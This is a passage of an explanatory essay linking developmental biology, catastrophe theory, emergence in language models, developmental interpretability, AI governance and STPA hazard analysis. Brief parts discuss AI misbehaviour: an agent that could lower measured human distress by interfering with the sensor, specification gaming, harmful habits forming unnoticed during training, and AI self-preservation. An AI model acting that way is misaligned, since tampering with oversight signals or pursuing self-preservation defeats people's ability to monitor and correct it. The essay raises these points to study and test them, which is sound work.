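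The experimenters changed the electrical state of the fragments. All cells maintain a voltage across their outer membranes, and many connect to their neighbours through gap junctions, channels that let ions and small molecules pass. In one species, temporarily blocking the gap junctions produced worms with a head at each end. *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* also reports that directly reducing the membrane voltage produced worms with two heads, while increasing it produced worms with none.

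When experimenters cut the two-headed worms again in plain water, long after the drug had gone, the pieces grew two heads again, though their genes hadn't changed. According to *Bioelectric networks*, this continues through repeated cutting until someone resets the electrical pattern. In a second species, the gap-junction blocker octanol gave some worms heads shaped like those of other flatworm species. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that octanol doesn't alter the worms' DNA and becomes undetectable within hours of washing.

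If voltage determines how many heads a worm grows, any drug that produces the same voltage pattern should produce the same number of heads, whichever channel or ion it acts on. Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that experiments have confirmed this. But voltage isn't the only control. Drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters can also produce headless and two-headed worms, and other researchers have grown heads in place of tails by silencing a single gene, *β-catenin*.

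*Bioelectric networks* describes the worm as having a memory of how many heads to grow, which an experimenter can rewrite from one to two. In ordinary technical terms, the tissue's electrical network, like a light switch, has at least two stable states, and a temporary push moves it from one to the other, where it stays. Both descriptions predict that the change will last, so the experiments, though valuable under either description, don't show that the cells have a goal in any sense beyond the technical one.

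### Whether goal language explains anything

By Levin's definition, something has a goal if goal-based methods, such as those of cybernetics, help engineers predict and control it. Even a bowling ball has a very small goal in this sense, because the builder of a roller coaster has to get it up the hill but can rely on it to roll down. The statement "cells have goals" therefore rules out nothing by itself. The testable claim is that treating tissue as goal-directed gives more control than other approaches do. Levin (2024) accepts a standard of this kind in *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, writing that the "acid test" is whether a framework leads to new discoveries, and that fitting it to discoveries afterwards doesn't count.

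James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne think the approach fails this test. In *Biological agency* they argue that there is no empirical evidence that talk of agency can advance experimental research. They say a goal can explain behaviour only if the goal can be detected from something other than the behaviour's outcome. Otherwise, if a stem cell dies instead of becoming a specialised cell, one could equally say that it failed to reach its goal or that death was the goal. They would rather explain apparent purpose through feedback mechanisms that natural selection has shaped.

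Philip Ball argues in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that agency is something mechanisms should explain, not an alternative to them. Biologists still use the word "photosynthesis" even though they can describe each chemical step. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not which way a particular hare will turn. Ball is right that a general term can refer to something real. But the planarian studies measured voltage, which already has a name, and it is less clear what "agency" adds.

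Levin's own reply is more practical. The Levin Lab page says that over 30 years the group has done experiments that rival views didn't suggest, which is the best argument for goal language. Someone who thinks a tissue stores a target will look for a brief treatment that changes the target permanently, and the group found one. Goal language has therefore been a good source of ideas for this group, but other biologists might have found the result without it, since gap-junction blockers are common laboratory drugs. One test would be to give two teams the same regeneration problem and have one work from goals and the other from ordinary feedback models.

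Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, allow goal language as shorthand, even for a heart, which is "for" pumping blood but can't keep itself going outside a body. They also warn that such language can mislead. For example, biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, which hid the fact that the workers collectively control her. To decide whether a thing might have goals of its own, Bourrat and Barron ask whether it could survive and reproduce if moved to a random place in its normal surroundings. Most organisms, many cells and whole bee colonies pass this test, while genes and most organs fail.

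They also find it hard to tell whether Levin means that cells really have goals or only behave as if they did. The difference matters for machines because, if "goal" is a convenient summary of what a tissue does, the term's success in biology gives no reason to expect hidden goals in a computer.

### Delayed gratification in a sorting algorithm

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) looked for unexpected abilities in sorting algorithms, the short programs that put numbers in order. They treated sorting as a simplified version of arranging organs from head to tail. Usually one program moves all the numbers, but here each number was a "cell" that followed its own rule. In their version of bubble sort, a cell swaps places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller. They also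 "froze" some cells, which then stopped following the rule.

The psychologist William James observed that a magnet held back from another by a piece of wood just presses against the wood, whereas an intelligent creature would go around. Zhang and colleagues looked for detours of this kind, which they call delayed gratification. They measured progress by "sortedness", the percentage of cells that are larger than the cell before them, with the first cell always counted. When sortedness falls and then rises,

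delayed gratification = (rise − fall) / fall

For bubble sort, the average was 0.24 with no frozen cells and 0.37 with three. For insertion sort, in which cells move only to the left, the average rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these algorithms backtrack more when they meet damaged cells, although nobody programmed this behavior.

A list of four numbers shows what the measure picks up. Here is bubble sort at work with no frozen cells:

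| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, so delayed gratification is (50 − 25) / 25 = 1, even though there was no obstacle or detour. The last column counts every pair in which a larger number comes before a smaller one, whether or not the two are neighbours. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order reduces this count by exactly one. Frozen cells prevent some swaps but can't cause a swap that puts neighbours in the wrong order, so bubble sort and insertion sort never increase the count. Programmers already rely on this property. *When would you ever want bubblesort?* describes running the algorithm for a short time on each frame of an animation, because the order improves with each bit of work.

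The plain account doesn't predict that the average will rise with the number of frozen cells. But frozen cells change which swaps happen and when, so the average could shift without any cell detecting damage, and about two-thirds of bubble sort's figure was there with no damage. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023) sets a higher standard for delayed gratification, under which the ability should belong to the system and not come from its parts or its design. The sorting rules never change with experience, while the paper suggests that this kind of ability can involve knowledge gained through experience, which changes how the parts relate to each other.

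Two other results have ordinary explanations. With one frozen cell that its neighbours could still move, bubble sort always finished sorting, because every pair of neighbours still contained a working cell that could make the swap. When Zhang and colleagues mixed cells that followed different rules, cells with the same rule clustered partway through the sort. In a mix of bubble sort and selection sort, the share of cells next to a cell of the same kind started at 50% and peaked at 72%. It reached 65% in a control where the two kinds differed only in label and followed the same rule. Selection sort needs fewer than half as many swaps as bubble sort, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its cells cluster because they reach their places first.

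### Levin on AI alignment

Levin draws on the sorting study in his essay *Short thoughts on AI alignment* to argue that even simple systems have goals and "intrinsic motivations" that their designers didn't put there. He argues that the real mind in a machine consists of what it does despite its design. He also says that human values differ too much for anyone to align AI with all of them, so people will have to choose which values to use and state their choice openly. That last point is sound and doesn't depend on biology.

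The sorting study tested Levin's claim about simple systems, in the sense that it found behaviour nobody had planned: the cells clustered without any code for clustering. But unplanned behaviour isn't enough to show a motivation. Traffic jams also form without being planned, and we explain them without attributing a goal to the traffic. To show that clustering was a goal, an experimenter could disturb the clusters and see whether the cells restored them in new ways, after accounting for the difference in speed.

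For other claims, the essay describes research but reports no results. Levin says his laboratory is investigating how closely a system's intrinsic motivations match the goals its designers tried to build in. He also suspects that we can learn little about whatever mind a language model may have from what it writes, and his group is developing ways to communicate with unusual biological minds as a first step. For such studies, researchers would need to specify beforehand what behaviour would count as a motivation and what simpler cause they would have to rule out.

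Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, shows how to do the second part. Very small programs took turns controlling a simulated bacterium. Each had a clock that ran down 20 times more slowly near food, and when its time was up, a mutated copy of a surviving program took over. The bacterium came to spend more time near food, but Shkolnikov gave up the interpretation that the programs had learned to steer because a constant backward push that used no sensors did just as well. After Shkolnikov changed the simulation so that a constant push was not enough, the programs evolved to use a local food signal, and the time spent near food rose from 3% to between 68% and 86%. The designer still chose the rule that food prolongs survival. Shkolnikov acknowledges that this rule selects among the programs, and that the paper's ideas about alignment remain untested.

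Levin's boldest claim is that people don't make minds so much as help them enter the physical world from a non-physical space of patterns. He calls this process "ingression" and acknowledges that the existence of the space is highly controversial. In the sorting study, every cluster follows from the rules, the starting list and the order in which the cells act. If a pattern also entered from elsewhere, the list would look the same. Like entelechy, ingression can't be tested until someone names an observation that would differ if it were true.

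The essay doesn't describe anything to do to an AI system, so it is more a set of questions and warnings than an alignment proposal. Its warning that AI systems may do things nobody intended is correct, but specification gaming already gives engineers a reason to expect that. Ingression would help them only if they could use it to work out which unintended behaviours to look for.

### From gap junctions to design rules

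In *Homeostatic Alignment*, written with the language model Claude Opus 4.6, Gauthier (2026) starts from Levin's work on how stress passes between cells through gap junctions, and proposes that AI systems should share human stress in a similar way. Gauthier offers four design rules. The first is to tie what the AI optimises to real-time signals of human wellbeing. The second is to reward honest self-correction. The third is to give the AI an identity that doesn't depend on particular hardware, so that it competes less to preserve itself. The fourth is to widen its objectives to cover more agents and longer periods.

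In ordinary terms, the first rule adds a penalty to the quantity that training reduces:

loss = task loss + *w* × measured human distress

This is close to Yoshida and Man's coupling formula, but with a person in place of the simulated partner. Gauthier has to rely on biometric proxies for the person's distress, perhaps heart rate, and hopes that robots with vulnerable bodies will eventually replace these proxies.

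A gap junction is a physical channel, so molecules from a stressed cell enter its neighbour. Nothing similar connects a person to a program, so someone has to choose the sensor, the weight *w* and whose distress counts. The connection can fail even in bodies, and cancer cells often have fewer working gap junctions than healthy ones. A designer would need to know what keeps the channel open and accurate when the AI would do better by closing it.

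Gauthier promises an experiment that could refute the framework. A useful one would let an AI agent lower a simulated person's measured distress either by fixing its cause or by interfering with the sensor. Researchers could count how often the agent chose each and compare the results with those of an agent given the same task and a plain instruction to leave the sensor alone.

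## Emergence, sudden transitions and developmental stages in neural networks

Turing's equations show how a smooth process can turn a uniform tissue into a striped one. In the 1960s the French mathematician René Thom began looking for a more general theory of how gradual causes produce sudden changes of form, in embryos or anywhere else. This became known as catastrophe theory. Its mathematics was correct, but many of its applications were empty. Decades later, language models seemed to acquire abilities abruptly as developers made them larger, and researchers again had to work out whether a sudden change needed a special explanation.

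### Catastrophe theory

Suppose a system has a single state, *x*, and settles wherever a quantity *V* is locally lowest, as a ball settles in a valley. The best-known case in catastrophe theory, the cusp, has

*V* = *x*⁴/4 − *ax*²/2 − *bx*

Someone outside the system slowly changes *a* and *b*. Suppose *a* is held at 3 while *b* rises from −3. The ball starts in the only valley, at about *x* = −2.1. A second valley appears when *b* passes −2, but the ball stays in the first one until *b* reaches 2. The first valley then disappears, and the ball rolls from *x* = −1 to *x* = 2. If *b* now falls, the ball doesn't jump back until *b* reaches −2. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. When *a* is zero or negative, there is only one valley, so the ball never jumps.

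Thom's theorem concerns systems that, like the ball, settle at the minimum of a smooth function. If at most four outside factors control such a system, its sudden jumps take only seven basic forms, including the cusp.

In *Catastrophe Theory* (1976), Christopher Zeeman, who gave the theory its name, applied the cusp to behaviour, starting with a dog that is both angry and afraid. Its rage shows in how far it opens its mouth, and its fear in how far it flattens its ears. Such a dog may attack or flee but is unlikely to do anything in between. In the model, if an attacking dog becomes steadily more frightened, it keeps attacking for a while, then suddenly runs. Zeeman used the same folded surface for arguments, self-pity, stock market crashes and wars. In the war model, threat and cost replace rage and fear.

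Zeeman also built a machine, from a cardboard disk and two rubber bands, that jumps as the cusp predicts. The machine works because the disk turns to the position where the energy stored in the rubber bands is lowest. Nobody has found a corresponding quantity in the dog. Zeeman suggested that something in the dog's brain must play this role, but admitted that the model could not yet explain the behaviour.

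In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) examined a version of the war model and argued that the catastrophes were "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist", that the models used no deep mathematics, and that Thom's theorem was uninformative for applications. The last point is the most damaging, because the theorem gives the shape of the surface near a cusp, and only after someone has stretched the axes to fit. It doesn't identify the factors that control a war, or how much threat is too much.

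Some of Zeeman's models made predictions. One was that a tropical fish chasing an intruder away from its nest should go farther from the nest than the point at which a fleeing fish turns to fight. A biologist could check this by measuring the two distances. But attempts to quantify human behaviour went badly. For a study of riots at Gartree prison in 1972, Zeeman measured "alienation" by punishments plus segregation, and "tension" by sickness plus applications to the governor plus welfare visits. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, generally defends the theory but accepts most of the criticism of this study.

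The mathematics behind catastrophe theory survived the criticism. Hassler Whitney had described the cusp and the simpler fold in 1955, before the theory existed, and Vladimir Arnold and colleagues later extended the classification. Even Sussmann and Zahler accepted that the theory could have applications in physics and engineering, where one can derive the function the system minimises. Rosser adds the example of a model of trout in the Great Lakes, which researchers used to study how to keep catches high without causing a collapse. He also thinks some of the criticism went too far. The critics called Zeeman's stock market model unscientific because some of its traders follow trends instead of forming rational expectations, which would be an odd reason to reject it today.

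Thom eventually agreed that the main criticism of catastrophe theory was "in essence well founded", but he still valued the theory as a way of classifying similar situations. Before the dispute, he had written that it favours a view of the world as a continual battle between archetypes, a view that no observation could count against.

### Emergence as an explanation

Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about the more popular word "emergence" in *The Futility of Emergence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He objects to people offering the noun as an explanation in itself. If it means that large-scale behaviour arises from small parts, it applies to everything bigger than a quark, and hearing that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon doesn't help us predict anything new. He doesn't object to the verb. Someone who says that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, according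 to a specific theory, has referred us to a model that we can check.

Yudkowsky suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence to see what changes. Minai claims that the values of a future general AI will be emergent. Without the adjective, the claim is that the AI will have values, so Minai's conclusion that nobody could foresee all its behaviour needs a separate argument.

A commenter on *Is Emergence Magic?*, a later reply to Yudkowsky's essay, objects that he attacked careless uses of the idea and ignored its leading proponents. The commenter recalls that when a reader offered superconductivity as a perfect example of emergence, Yudkowsky answered that non-superconductivity was one too. But the word can rule something out. Calling the turning of a flock of starlings emergent usually means that no bird leads it, which would be false if someone discovered a leader. Calling it emergent still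 doesn't explain how the flock turns. To explain that, we need the rules each bird follows, and once we have them we don't need the word.

### Did language models gain abilities suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave "emergent" a usable definition. An ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

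In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation, which was that the suddenness often came from how researchers scored the answers. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens and the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right, a metric called exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. Here are six imaginary models, each ten times larger than the one before:

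| Model | Each token right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 99% | 90.4% |

The middle column rises steadily, but the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates this jump further, because on 100 questions the first model would score exactly zero about 90% of the time, and the second more than half the time.

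The addition figures fit this account fairly well. If the answers have three digits and the model gets each digit right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% imply per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy therefore rose by about 22 percentage points over roughly one doubling in model size, then by 50 points over nearly four more doublings. It rose more slowly per doubling in the range where accuracy on whole answers seemed to take off. The jump also looks sharper because there was no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. As *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out, a curve of the form *x*ⁿ looks like a sudden change when one samples it at only a few points.

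*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) disputes whether the smooth metrics are the right ones. For some multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. If a question has four options and each is equally likely to be right, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so a smooth metric can improve while the ability is still absent. The paper plots performance against the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and reports that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain level, even with continuous metrics.

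Both sides can be right about different tasks. The share of correct digits is a reasonable measure of partial progress in addition, but a model that has become better calibrated on multiple-choice questions hasn't necessarily got any closer to the answer. For safety, exact match is sometimes the metric that matters, because a program to break into a computer may not work at all until every step is right. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is useful in practice because a smoother measure could give advance warning of such a capability, if someone has thought of the task and knows how to score partial success.

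In late 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a third view, from Sheng Lu and colleagues, who attribute the abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). This reduces many questions to one, but we would still need to explain how larger models become better at in-context learning.

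### What would count as emergence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think both sides have been arguing about the wrong thing. In physics, emergence doesn't require a jump. It requires a shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density, without following any molecules. Krakauer and colleagues say the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

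- Scaling: adding more parts produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly into such an organisation, as in a phase transition.
- Compression: the system uses a compressed internal representation to do its task better.
- Novel bases: the system finds a new "alphabet" in which to encode regularities.
- Generalisation: abilities acquired on one task help with different ones.

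They also distinguish two ways order arises. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts produce something complicated, as when atoms form a crystal. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes its complexity from its surroundings, as brains and language models do. Claims of emergence in a trained network need stronger evidence, because training adjusts every part of the network towards good performance. A sudden improvement is not enough, since nobody would call it emergence when a program that may have failed every test passes them all once someone adds a missing loop.

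A test score therefore can't settle the matter, and researchers have to look inside the network. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which summarizes the game much more briefly than the list of moves. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and they see only weak evidence that the model uses it to choose moves.

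Requiring "at least some of" five conditions is a loose standard that two people could apply differently. The minimum requirement is better because someone who claims emergence has to produce the shorter description, which others can then test. The claim fails if the description doesn't predict the network's behaviour.

### The learning coefficient

Developmental interpretability is a research programme that studies the structure inside neural networks as it forms. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares studying a finished network to anatomy, and studying one during training to embryology. The programme is relevant to alignment because two networks that behave the same in tests may work differently inside, and so may behave differently in new situations. If harmful structure forms at a recognisable stage, developers might notice it before it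 affects behaviour.

Researchers can estimate a quantity associated with these biological terms, the learning coefficient *λ*. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings do nearly the same thing. If a model has one weight, *w*, and its loss exceeds the minimum by *w*², the loss is within 0.0001 of the minimum when *w* is between −0.01 and 0.01. If the excess is *w*⁴ instead, *w* can be between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. As the allowed excess *ε* gets smaller, the first range shrinks in proportion to *ε*^(1/2) and the second in proportion to *ε*^(1/4). The learning coefficient is this exponent, so it is 1/2 for the first model and 1/4 for the second.

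With many weights, we measure a volume instead of a range. An ordinary weight adds ½ to *λ*, and a weight that makes no difference adds nothing, so *λ* is roughly half the number of weights that matter. A solution with a low *λ* is simple in the sense that its weights need little precision.

Watanabe's main formula concerns a Bayesian learner, which begins with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. For a large number of training examples, *n*, a region of settings has a free energy of approximately

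*F* = *nL* + *λ* ln *n*

where *L* is the lowest average loss in the region. This free energy is the "surprise" from the example of the door, applied to a whole data set. The learner favours the region with the lowest *F*. The first term rewards fit and the second penalises complexity. Since *n* grows much faster than ln *n*, fit matters more and more as data accumulate.

Suppose one region contains a simple solution and another a complex solution. The complex one has a loss that is lower by 0.01 and a learning coefficient that is higher by 10. It wins once 0.01*n* exceeds 10 ln *n*:

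| Examples | Gain in fit | Cost of complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 90 |
| 9,118 | 91 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99 |

The switch comes near 9,100 examples, and it is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on *F*. The odds are about 19,000 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 8,000 examples, and about 2,700 to 1 in favour of the complex one at 10,000. Here a smooth change in the amount of data produces a sudden change in the probability the learner assigns to each solution, and the formula can be used to calculate where the change occurs, which Zeeman could not do for wars.

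However, nobody trains a large network this way. A Bayesian learner considers all settings of the weights at once, whereas ordinary training starts from one random setting and adjusts it in small steps to reduce the loss. It may never reach the region that the formula favours, for example because it gets stuck in another. The formula also describes what happens as the number of examples grows, not as training continues. A network that trains repeatedly on the same 10,000 examples may pass through several stages while *n* stays the same. A crossover at 9,118 examples therefore doesn't predict a change at any particular training step. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training favours the same regions as the Bayesian learner.

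### Watching a small transformer develop

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues (2025) looked for such a connection in two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One learned to predict text, and the other to fit straight-line relationships from examples. The team repeatedly estimated a local version of *λ*, which describes the loss near the network's current weights. They used the points where the estimate levelled off to divide training into stages, then checked what else had changed in each stage.

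The text model had 3 million parameters and trained for 50,000 steps, divided into five stages. In the third and fourth stages, which ended at around step 17,000, it developed an induction circuit. If "the cat" occurs earlier in a passage and "the" occurs again, this circuit raises the probability that "cat" comes next. One kind of component in the circuit records which token came before each position, and another uses that record to find the earlier "the" and copy what followed it.

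The stages therefore matched real changes inside the model, which is encouraging. But a network changes in many ways over thousands of steps, and a researcher who checks enough measurements will find something to report in any long period. It would be useful to know whether *λ* identifies the important moments better than simpler signals, such as the slope of the loss curve or the score on a few test tasks. A match in timing also doesn't show that the Bayesian trade-off caused the changes.

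*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studied the same text model and three others that differed only in their random starting weights and data order. The model has 16 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. For each token in its context, Wang and colleagues calculated 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one per head. Roughly, a susceptibility measures whether small random changes to a head's weights that make the model worse overall also make the token less likely. If they do, the head helps predict the token, and the susceptibility is negative. If they make the token more likely, the head hinders that prediction, and the susceptibility is positive.

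They then used a standard program for visualising gene activity in cells to plot each token's 16 numbers as a single dot in a flat picture. The dots form a long thin shape that they call the "rainbow serpent". They say it has a head, a tail, a back and a belly, and call this arrangement a "body plan". A token's position along the serpent's length reflects whether the heads on average support or oppose it. This one direction accounts for 99% of the variation at step 900 and 95% at the end of training.

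The serpent thickens as the induction circuit forms. The second direction accounts for 2.3% of the variation among repeated phrases at step 9,000 and 6.4% at step 17,500. Researchers already knew about the circuit, so this was a check on the method. Wang and colleagues then looked at another large change in the picture, in which a group of dots separates from the body and later rejoins it as a "spacing fin". These dots represent spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces, and those near the fin's edge tend to have more spaces before them, sometimes hundreds. The model had apparently learned to count spaces, which nobody had noticed before. All four models had a similar serpent, although they used different attention heads for the same jobs.

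The metaphor could be dropped here, since "tracking 16 measurements per token over training" describes the method completely. Other people can repeat the procedure, and it led to a specific new claim, which someone could test by disabling parts of the network and checking whether it still counts correctly. Wang and colleagues don't yet know how the counting works. They also caution that the flattened picture can distort distances, that the fin may be prominent partly because of how they divided text into tokens, and that the method may not be useful for larger models.

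As with addition, how abruptly the induction circuit seems to develop depends on what one measures. By two measures of behaviour, most of the development happened in the fourth stage. By a measure of how strongly the two kinds of component are connected, it began around step 2,000 and proceeded more gradually, with a change of pace near step 8,500.

Thom's proposal that the stages of an embryo's development correspond to mathematical catastrophes reappears in this work. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the changes they see correspond to changes in the geometry of the loss. They have an advantage over Zeeman because training actually reduces the loss and anyone can calculate it. Waddington's landscape similarly became a model only after someone fitted it to cells. But the loss depends on millions of weights, so the list of seven catastrophes helps little. The conjecture is also untested.

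Showing that a method can detect when a model learns to count spaces falls far short of showing that it can detect deception. A more relevant experiment would train several models so that some of them gradually acquire a known harmful habit. One team would watch only the learning coefficient and the susceptibilities, and another would watch only ordinary test results. If the first team didn't notice the habit earlier than the second, developmental interpretability would have failed as a warning system, at least for that habit.

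### Complexity theory and AI governance

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, apply this vocabulary to regulation. They describe AI systems and their surroundings as complex systems, with sudden new abilities, feedback loops and failures that spread from one system to another. They recommend that regulators be able to act early and on a large scale, that rules change as new information arrives, and that the threshold for intervening take account of how risks spread.

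Kolt and colleagues base part of their case on comparing new AI abilities to water freezing or boiling. Krakauer and colleagues give a good reason to doubt this comparison. Temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a model combines its size with the amount and content of its training data. But the recommendations of Kolt and colleagues don't depend on the comparison. They also mention that OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, when earlier models had managed 2% and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for several years. If leading experts can be this wrong, regulators should plan for surprises, whether or not the underlying progress was smooth.

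The recommendation to keep rules adaptable doesn't depend on complexity theory either. It follows from how quickly the technology changes, and Kolt and colleagues list four governance frameworks that already had some way of being updated. Their suggestion that automated oversight may have to replace some manual checks also requires only simple arithmetic about fleets of AI agents.

The case for acting early is stronger when harm can spread exponentially. If a fault in one AI system spreads to others and the number affected doubles every week, it affects 32 systems after five weeks and 1,024 after ten. If it spreads to just one more system each week, the figures are 6 and 11. Waiting from week five to week ten for better evidence multiplies the harm by 32 in the first case and less than doubles it in the second. The burden of acting early, such as extra safeguards, often grows only in proportion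 to time. Kolt and colleagues use this contrast to refine the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act before they are certain of harm. Critics say the principle can justify blocking almost anything. The refined version supports early action only against risks that are likely to spread fast, so someone could argue against a particular intervention by showing that the risk is unlikely to spread that way.

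This argument requires only the arithmetic of exponential growth, but predicting which faults will spread that way requires complexity theory. Reuven Cohen, who co-wrote the paper, studies networks, and researchers in that field have modelled how a power cut can disable parts of the internet, which in turn causes more power cuts. In these models, the outcome depends on how the networks are connected, and a little initial damage can be enough to bring down both networks. Kolt and colleagues therefore want regulators to consider how closely an AI system is connected to others, and regard systems that run in isolation as less dangerous. They leave a model of such connections for AI and a threshold for intervention to future work. A regulator could begin by recording which hospitals, banks and power companies depend on the same AI model, and what each would do if it failed.

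## Systems theory as a safety procedure: Leveson's hazard analysis

Asking what would happen if a widely used AI model failed is a simple form of hazard analysis, the search for ways in which a system could cause harm. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has based a method of hazard analysis on systems theory. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the method in enough detail for other engineers to follow. Leveson and Thomas say that engineers using the method need only basic systems theory, not the complexity science that grew out of it.

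### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers using older methods look mainly for parts that can fail. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the parts of a system and work out how each could fail and what would happen next. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Leveson and Thomas argue that such methods miss accidents in which every part works as designed.

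One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs were supposed to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements didn't mention it, so the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. In a less serious case, a car rental company in Washington state installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device disabled cars travelling by ferry, and tow trucks had to drag them off the boats.

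Leveson's accident model, called STAMP, treats safety as a matter of control. A controller gives commands, receives feedback and keeps the system within limits, called constraints. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. But Leveson and Thomas use "control" very broadly, to include backup parts, training, laws, insurance, workplace culture and even self-interest. If a bolt snaps, we can say someone had inadequate control over bolt quality. They consider it an advantage that the model leaves out no causes, but this also means that "accidents come from inadequate control" fails the exclusion test. The narrower claim that some accidents involve no broken part passes, and the lander supports it. We can also test whether people who use Leveson's method find more hazards.

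### A worked example

The method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI system that reads a patient's latest blood test each morning and recommends that day's dose of a drug. A clinician orders that dose or a different one, and a nurse gives it.

The analysts begin by listing losses, which are outcomes that the people involved find unacceptable. Here the loss is serious harm to the patient. They then list hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Here the hazard is a drug level in the patient's blood above 15 mg per litre or below 4. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the level must stay between 4 and 15. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to use the word "unsafe" when describing hazards, because "aircraft experiences unsafe flight" doesn't specify what to prevent. "The AI becomes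 misaligned" would be a poor hazard for the same reason.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands point down and feedback points up. The clinician's order goes down to the nurse, who gives the drug to the patient. The blood results go up to the AI and the clinician, and the AI's recommendation goes up to the clinician, who supervises the AI. Each controller has a "process model", its picture of the thing it controls. The AI's process model includes an estimate of how strongly the patient responds to the drug.

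The analysts then take each command and ask how it could lead to a hazard, using four standard headings. For the clinician's order, the results might include these:

| Heading | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The clinician orders no dose when the level is about to fall below 4 |
| Given | The clinician orders 400 mg for a patient who needs 200 mg |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The clinician orders a dose before the morning's blood result arrives |
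| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A standing order continues after the patient's kidneys begin to fail |

Leveson and Thomas call these headings "provably complete". That is plausible, since an action in the wrong amount counts under the second heading, but an analyst could still miss cases that belong under each one.

Finally, the analysts look for causal scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action. One common cause in the handbook is a controller that assumes its earlier command was carried out. Suppose that the target level is 10 and that the level is proportional to the dose. On Monday the AI recommends 200 mg, but the clinician orders 100 mg as a precaution. On Tuesday the level is 5. The AI is not told about the change, so it calculates that 200 mg produced this level and recommends 400 mg. A different clinician sees that the level is low and approves the recommendation.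 Because the level of 5 came from only 100 mg, 400 mg raises it to 20, twice the target.

No component failed. The blood test was accurate, the AI calculated correctly from the information it had, and both clinicians acted reasonably. But the AI receives no information about the dose actually given, which shows up in the diagram as a missing arrow. The analysts can therefore add the constraints that the AI must calculate from the dose the nurse recorded and must make no recommendation if that record is missing. A programmer could implement and test both. A careful engineer might have noticed the problem without STPA, but the diagram makes it easier to see.

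### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) points out that earlier comparisons with methods like FMEA came from people who had helped develop STPA. It compares the two methods on a car system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond.

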